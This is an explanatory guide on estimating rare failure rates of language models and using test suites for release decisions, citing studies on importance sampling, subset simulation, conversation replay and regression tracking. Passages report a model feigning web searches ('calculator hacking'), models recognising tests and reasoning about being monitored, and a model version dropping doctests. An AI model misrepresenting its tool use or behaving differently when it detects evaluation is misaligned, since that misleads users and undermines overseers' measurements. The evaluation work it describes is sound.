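Each template had only about 100,000 versions, so the researchers could run them all and calculate the true failure rates. They used these rates to exclude settings whose intervals missed the true rate too often, then reported the most efficient of the rest. A product team that doesn't know its model's failure rate has to choose settings without this check.

Even so, the estimates showed differences between the models that an ordinary accuracy score would not show. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, with failure rates of 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. These rates are at least 25 times as high as the 0.001% in the paper's title.

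### When the proposal misses a failure region

Importance sampling is unbiased only if Q gives a nonzero probability to every input on which the model might fail. In the earlier example, suppose another 0.5% of inputs fail 20% of the time and nobody has noticed. The true failure rate is then about 0.2%. If the team samples only from the known risky 1%, its estimate will settle at 0.1%, however many runs it does.

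Reserving a small share of runs for ordinary inputs offers limited protection against missing the second group. If 5% of the 3,800 runs use inputs from outside the known risky group, there is an 82% chance that none of these 190 runs fails. If none does, the estimate is still about 0.1%, half the true rate, with an apparent relative error of only 5%. If half the runs use inputs from outside the known group, the chance of missing the second group falls to about 14%.

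In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often very small language models would choose a particular next word or word fragment, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model calls, and they checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall. But it gives an estimate of zero whenever its search finds no input that triggers the output, so a zero doesn't show that the output is impossible.

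Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need a triggering input. One method records the model's internal activity on n ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. Some of the resulting n² artificial records are extreme enough to produce the rare output. This method was less accurate than importance sampling, partly because uncorrelated parts aren't always independent. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

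### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Subset simulation needs a measure of how close each response came to failing, but the team doesn't need to know where the failures are. Suppose a failure is a response longer than 20,000 tokens. The team draws inputs from its chosen distribution, keeps the 10% with the longest responses, and makes small random changes to those inputs. It accepts a change only if the new response is still longer than the cutoff for that top 10%, and it follows rules that keep the sample in proportion to the original probabilities. It then keeps the top 10% of the new set and repeats these steps until many responses exceed 20,000 tokens.

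If each completed level keeps a share p₀ of the inputs, the estimated probability of failure after L levels is

p₀ᴸ × (failures in the last set / size of the last set).

With three completed levels at 0.1 and 20 failures among the last 100 responses, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. This takes 370 runs, because the ten inputs kept at each level carry over to the next. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, 370 direct samples would have a 93% chance of containing no failures. The estimate is rough, with a relative standard error of about 56% even if all the samples were independent. The error is larger in practice because inputs made by altering other inputs tend to resemble them.

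In RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. They started with up to 1,000 prompts and added 900 at each later level. With 1,000 prompts at the first level, estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 4,600 prompts in total, with a relative error of at least 21%. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million prompts for the same precision. The team compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but they make no claim about its accuracy at rates much lower than in those cases.

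For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the length thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. The estimated probability of a response reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.034%, based on 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen no answer.

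These figures are failure rates on prompts that RareTrap generates, not on customers' requests. To make small changes to prompts while keeping track of their probability, RareTrap turns a list of random numbers into 40 words or word fragments, using the vocabulary of a second model called the surrogate. The prompts bear little resemblance to ordinary requests, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones sent to Claude. Changing the surrogate changes the distribution of prompts. For Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open-weight model, the estimated rate of repetitive responses was 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their results "controlled reference measures" and say they don't estimate how common failures are in deployment.

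A team could apply subset simulation to realistic inputs, such as templates filled with values from its logs, but many failures have no useful measure of severity. When an assistant gives the wrong refund date, for example, there may be no milder version of the error to guide the next step. Even where a measure exists, it can lead the search away from a failure. If one unusual product code causes an endless response while similar codes get short answers, the early levels will discard the similar codes, and the method may never reach the unusual one.

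Splitting can also estimate how often a single prompt leads to failure, which matters if a product sends the same prompt thousands of times a day. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at several points and group its unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy responses in groups that seem likely to fail but have few members, and drop some from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if a group with a total weight of 0.02 ends up with 25 copies, each has a weight of 0.0008. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

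In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply related methods from physics to a tiny model trained on children's stories to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate a fine-tuned model's failure rate by first making the failure more common. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities, continue in the same direction well past the probabilities it had before fine-tuning, and then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. All of these methods need access to the model's word probabilities or internal activity, or at least the ability to continue unfinished responses.

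### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a sample

A prompt that has never produced a failure may still have a small chance of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured this chance for each prompt in a small sample and used the highest values to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

Suppose a team measures the failure probability of each of 1,000 prompts. The tenth-highest is 10⁻⁴ and the highest is 10⁻³, so roughly one prompt in 100 reaches 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³. Looking at ten times as many prompts moves the exponent a quarter of the way to zero, from −4 to −3. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.25 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and −1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which means they would fail about 0.6% and 2% of the time.

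Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in each sample. They assumed that −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n, where p is the failure probability that one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory predicts this relationship for a common family of distributions. A team can also use the forecast probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure. The formula for repeated requests, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, becomes 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) when each prompt i has its own failure probability pᵢ. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%.

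The researchers tested whether Claude models from 2024 would reveal information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. Their method fits a line to the highest values, and its forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the values, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

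An error of up to a factor of ten may be acceptable when deciding whether to investigate further, but it is too large for comparing two similar models. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, but customers may start using the product differently, and people who want to cause a failure will adapt to the model. The forecast depends on only ten values, so another random sample can give a noticeably different result. If a rare group of prompts follows a different pattern and none of them is in the sample, the forecast does not account for it.

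Measuring each prompt's failure probability can also take a lot of computation. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of one exact output directly from the model's word probabilities. When many outputs counted as failures, they had to generate at least 100 responses to each prompt. With 100 responses per prompt, a sample of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 runs, and a prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts will usually show no failures.

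### Replaying real conversations

A precise estimate is of little use to a product team if the test inputs are unlike its traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) addressed this by replaying real conversations. The researchers randomly sampled conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader examined the new model's real replies so the researchers could check their predictions.

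The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

Among disallowed-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. OpenAI's set of hard prompts, selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them, was right in only 54%. The hard prompts measure only disallowed content. Across all categories with changes of that size, replay was right 84% of the time. This supports keeping a random sample of traffic alongside a stress-test suite, since a suite of selected failures may not show whether a problem is growing.

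Replay did less well against the simplest forecast, that every rate will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but the researchers' planned test gave no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). By a simpler measure of error, replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the other 9. A team can't use replay only for the categories that will change, because nobody knows which those are before the release.

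The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. The replay estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. If the software had matched the product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replay can find a new problem even when it estimates the rate badly. An automated review of replayed conversations would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

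Replay also makes tests harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a particular file often revealed that a transcript was a test. They also measured how often the model mentioned being tested while reasoning, and how often it reasoned about being monitored. On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. These results show that replay removes many clues, but not how much those clues change a model's behaviour.

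Agents are harder to replay because the files and services they used may have changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause serious damage. The researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff and had a language model imitate the tools. When the simulator had little information, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. When it also had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

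Outsiders can try the same approach with public conversations. The researchers tested this using 100,000 conversations from WildChat for each model. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. Their estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

Because replay samples directly, it doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed to measure a rare failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Replay also tests only the next reply, and it counts whatever the grader flags as a failure. If the grader makes the same mistakes before and after the release, a forecast can match the later measurement even though both are wrong.

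### Scoring estimates of rare events

Researchers who compare these methods need a score that treats 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million as very different, although both are close to zero. Williams and colleagues reported the factor by which an estimate was wrong, so an estimate that was ten times too high counted the same as one that was ten times too low. Wu and Hilton used a score called the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is

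p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This loss suits failures that are dangerous to underestimate, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a team would not have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. In their tests on small models, this choice affected which method scored best. Their method, which uses the model's internal activity to split a rare event into steps, often did best when the two errors counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method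 could do better because it tended to overestimate. A team should therefore decide how to weigh the two errors before it compares methods.

### What each approach needs and can't see

| Approach | What it needs | What it estimates | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A known input distribution and a good idea of which inputs are risky | The failure rate under that distribution | Failures on inputs that the proposal never or hardly ever draws |
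| Subset simulation | A measure of severity, and inputs that allow small changes | The chance of reaching a given severity under a chosen distribution | Sudden failures with no milder versions nearby |
| Extrapolation from the worst cases | The failure probability of each prompt in a random sample | The highest failure probability, or the chance of any failure, among many more prompts | Kinds of failure missing from the sample, and changes in how people use the product |
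| Replay of real conversations | Recent traffic that the team may use, a reliable grader and a close copy of the product's tools | How often the new model's next reply goes wrong in similar traffic | Failures too rare for the sample, new uses, and problems that develop over later messages |

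## Using the suite for release decisions and keeping it current

Before a team runs the suite on a candidate model, it should write down which results would stop the release. One rule sets a maximum failure rate for each slice. Another requires that total failures, weighted by traffic and severity, don't rise. If the team waits until the results are in, it can usually find a weighting that favours the model it already prefers.

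### A release choice

Suppose a candidate for the support assistant handles ambiguous requests better than the current model but does worse on rare API use.

| Slice | Limit | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Degraded screenshots | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Rare API use | 45% | 40% | 55% |
| Failures a month | 23,500 | 23,500 | 21,400 |

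The candidate has 3,600 fewer failures a month on ambiguous requests and 1,500 more on rare API use, so it has fewer failures overall. But if an API failure is five times as bad as any other, the extra 1,500 count as 7,500, and the candidate is worse. The break-even ratio is 2.4. Reasonable colleagues could put the ratio above or below that, so they should agree on it before the run.

The 45% limit rules out the candidate at any cost ratio. Such limits protect small slices, which have little weight in a total, and help when the cost estimates are rough. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that blocks a release only for serious regressions. In a pilot with successive versions of text classifiers, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some of the regressions occurred in versions that were better overall.

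A limit also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate must stay below 25%. A model that fails 60 of 300 tests just passes, because its interval ends at 24.9%, but one that fails 15 of 75 has the same 20% failure rate and doesn't pass, because its interval ends at 30.4%. This rule keeps a team from passing a slice by running fewer tests on it.

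The table assumes that ordinary requests fail as often as before, but 300 tests are too few to establish this. A rise from 0.5% to 0.73% would cancel the whole reduction of 2,100 failures, and detecting it with separate samples would take about 18,000 ordinary requests per model. That many requests would have to come from replayed conversations or live use.

Totals also hide which answers changed. *AgentDevel* (2026) bases its release decision on the examples that a candidate breaks and those it fixes, the same counts that a paired comparison uses. In Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, the term for a newly broken answer is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is

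share of answers now wrong, among those the old model got right.

If the candidate fails 60 of the 180 API tests that the current model passed and passes 15 that the current model failed, the regression rate is 33%. Someone should read those 60 failures, since most of them may have a single cause.

The team may be able to use both models. In a proof of concept, Sheng and Lu tested a system that sends risky inputs back to the old model. For this team, a filter that sent 80% of the rare API requests, and nothing else, to the current model would cut the extra failures from 1,500 to 300. But the team would have to maintain two models, and individual flips are difficult to predict. Across updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no single warning signal worked best for every task and update.

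### Simulated customers at Nubank

After offline tests, Nubank, a digital bank, tries candidate agents on simulated customers before real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe how language models play customers with card problems and respond to whatever the candidate agent writes. When the agent calls a tool that could change an account, the simulator intercepts the call and generates a plausible result. The results have to stay consistent, so a record the agent looks up twice should be the same both times.

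Each round starts with a hypothesis and a criterion for success. The team runs the current agent and the candidate under the same simulator settings and grades both the same way. Candidates that meet the criterion may go on to a live test with some of the bank's customers.

In one series of versions, a grading model counted unnecessary transfers to human staff. The first version made them in 22.4% of conversations. After two manual revisions of the instructions, the rate rose to 34.0%. It was 16.0% in the fifth version, which was revised with the help of simulated examples. The simulation also exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software for recognising a model's tool calls.

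Later, the team ran 29 configurations of the agent through more than 16,000 simulated conversations. One model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, matched or beat the current model on three of four criteria, but its failure rate on retrieving information was 35.2%, compared with 2.4% for the current model. The team reduced these failures by changing the instructions, then tested the model live. In that test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and customer satisfaction didn't change significantly.

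The study is better evidence that simulation finds large faults than that it can rank similar versions. The transfer rates are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 conversations per version. If so, the 95% interval for the improvement from 22.4% to 16.0% runs from about −0.5 to 13.3 percentage points. Alcobaça and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real failure scores for four versions of an earlier agent. With only four versions, that correlation has a p-value of 0.26, although the simulation did correctly identify the best and worst versions.

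The paper's most striking result is a 36.7-point gain in a customer satisfaction score. The gain is relative to the new agent's predecessor, which handled a narrower range of requests, so it doesn't show how much the simulation contributed. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

The simulated customers also wrote too much, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19 for real customers. The simulation probably contained too few of the short messages that leave out a detail.

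The simulator generated the tool results itself, so it couldn't test the bank's own systems. The simulated conversation would look the same even if the real system failed to save an address change or a slow database made customers give up. Alcobaça and colleagues list backend behaviour, delays, stored data and side effects as untested.

### Limited rollout and monitoring

In a limited rollout, a small share of users gets the new model while the rest keep the old one. The team should randomly assign users, not individual requests, so that nobody switches models in the middle of a task. It should decide in advance which results would end the trial and make sure it can restore the old model quickly. If the model can issue refunds or delete files, a person should approve those actions at first.

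Such a trial can detect a large change in a rare slice with fairly few graded requests. If 10% of the support assistant's users get the candidate for a month, they will send about 1,000 requests that involve rare APIs. Grading about 170 of these per model is enough to detect a rise from 40% to 55%. Confirming the fall in the overall failure rate, from 2.35% to 2.14%, would take about 78,000 graded requests per model. Both figures are for independent requests. The team will need more because one user's requests tend to resemble each other.

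After release, the team should keep grading a random sample of traffic and compare each slice's failure rate with the suite's forecast. If the forecast was 9% for ambiguous requests and the sample shows 15%, the tests are probably too easy, or users have started sending harder requests. Failures that don't fit any slice reveal kinds of input missing from the coverage table.

Monitoring also keeps the traffic shares up to date. If rare API use grew from 10,000 to 30,000 requests a month and ambiguous requests stayed at 60,000, the candidate would add 4,500 API failures and prevent only 3,600 failures on ambiguous requests. It would then be the worse choice even if all failures were equally serious.

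### Keeping the tests current

A suite needs several parts because a single set of tests can't both change with the product and stay fixed so that results can be compared over time.

| Part | Who sees the tests | When they change | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | Everyone | Only to repair or remove faulty tests | Comparing versions over the years |
| Rotating part | Everyone | Every few months | New features, new uses and recent incidents |
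| Hidden part | Only the people who run the release test | When developers may have learned what is in it | Release decisions |

When the rotating part changes, the team should run the old model on the new tests too. Otherwise the team can't tell whether a lower score comes from a worse model or harder tests.

Eventually there will be some tests that every model passes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a test with a 100% pass rate can still reveal a regression but not an improvement. A behaviour can also disappear in one model version and return in a later one. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 kept all the doctests (small usage examples that double as tests) when it wrote Python code. Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. A team that had stopped testing for this behaviour after Haiku 3 would have missed the regression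 in Haiku 3.5.

A sensible rule is to move a test to a separate regression set once several successive versions have passed it in repeated runs. The team still runs that set before each release but leaves it out of the main score. Moving tests changes the main score even if the model stays the same. If a model passes 240 of 300 tests and the team moves 100 that it always passes, its score falls from 80% to 70%. The team should delete a test only if it is faulty beyond repair or the feature it tests no longer exists.

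For whole test sets, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point where the top models can no longer be told apart and their scores are near the observed ceiling. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error:

saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²).

The index gave high or very high values for 29 of 60 language benchmarks, but this result depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the formula uses √n in place of the number of questions, n. If the best model scores 95% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, the index is 0.70. It would be below 0.001 if the formula used the full 400. A product team that has the result of every test can use a paired comparison instead.

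Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Their comparison provides little evidence about hidden test subsets that a team replaces regularly, and they recommend rotating hidden subsets.

Hidden tests matter because developers work towards the examples they can see. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from a written description and two example cases. The finished agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on six hidden cases. The hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out, so much of the gap reflects missing coverage rather than memorised answers. A team whose suite omits part of the product's specification can expect the same kind of gap.

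Developers can also overfit to hidden tests they have never read if they use the scores to choose between versions. If they try 20 equally good prompts and keep the one with the best score, that score will, on average, overstate how well the prompt works. The team should therefore use the hidden tests only for candidates that are otherwise ready for release.

The team should turn incidents into new tests within days, while the logs still exist. It can shorten the input and look for the cause, as it would with a failure found by a search, then add the confirmed slice to the rotating part of the suite.

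### Training on the failures

Developers naturally want to add failed tests to the training data. The model may then pass those tests but still fail on other inputs in the same slice. Unlike with accidental contamination, the team knows which tests it can no longer trust because it added them deliberately.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, measured the effect with the CheckList suites for three tasks. They trained BERT models, small language models from 2018, on a mixture of ordinary data and suite examples. They then tested them on new examples of the behaviours in the training data, on behaviours they had left out, and on whole capabilities they had left out, such as negation. The paper combines suite and ordinary scores, but the pass rates on the suite can be calculated from them:

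| Tests | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before training on the suite | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| New examples of trained behaviours | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Behaviours left out of training | 91% | 68% | 54% |
| Capabilities left out of training | 71% | 60% | 52% |

Training the reading model on the suite nearly eliminated failures on the trained behaviours but didn't reduce failures on the others. The sentiment model did much better on behaviours it hadn't trained on, so this kind of training can sometimes generalise. The training mixture also needed ordinary data. When the last stage of training used only suite examples, the reading model still passed roughly 90% of the tests, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%.

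Current models are far larger and may generalise better, but a recent example with a different method is still discouraging. The agent in *DeepEdu-F* (2026) received a written lesson after each failure. Over 500 tasks, 115 of its 142 failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure. Similar tasks would produce some similar failures even if most lessons worked, so 81% is not the share of lessons that failed.

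To find out whether a fix works beyond the training examples, the team needs new tests with the same suspected cause. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) distinguishes four kinds, all of which can be used to test the assistant that counted a 30-day refund period from the sign-up date instead of the renewal on 5 February.

| Sibling | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
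| Positive: the same correction applies | A customer joined on 1 April, renewed on 1 June and asks for a refund on 20 June | Yes |
| Negative: it looks similar, but the correction doesn't apply | The original customer asks how long they have been with the company | Count from the sign-up date |
| Boundary: one changed condition reverses the answer | The original customer asks on 8 March | No, the period ended on 7 March |
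| Stress: the same problem with distractions | The original request also mentions a training session and an invoice date | Yes |

The negative sibling detects a model that has learned to count from the renewal date regardless of the question. Staff who haven't seen the training data should write the siblings, and nobody should train models on these siblings.

In the earlier example, the assistant answered 14 of 40 such refund requests wrongly. Suppose developers train on all 40 and the assistant then gets every one right, but it gets 12 of 40 fresh siblings wrong. The score on the old tests has risen from 65% to 100%, with no good evidence that customers will notice any improvement. The team should move the original 40 out of the main score and use the siblings to judge the fix.

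### Robustness under the EU AI Act

Companies usually choose their own release thresholds, but the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be robust. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use it. The cybersecurity requirement covers inputs designed to make a model fail and calls for countermeasures where appropriate.

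Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and requires no particular test suite. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.
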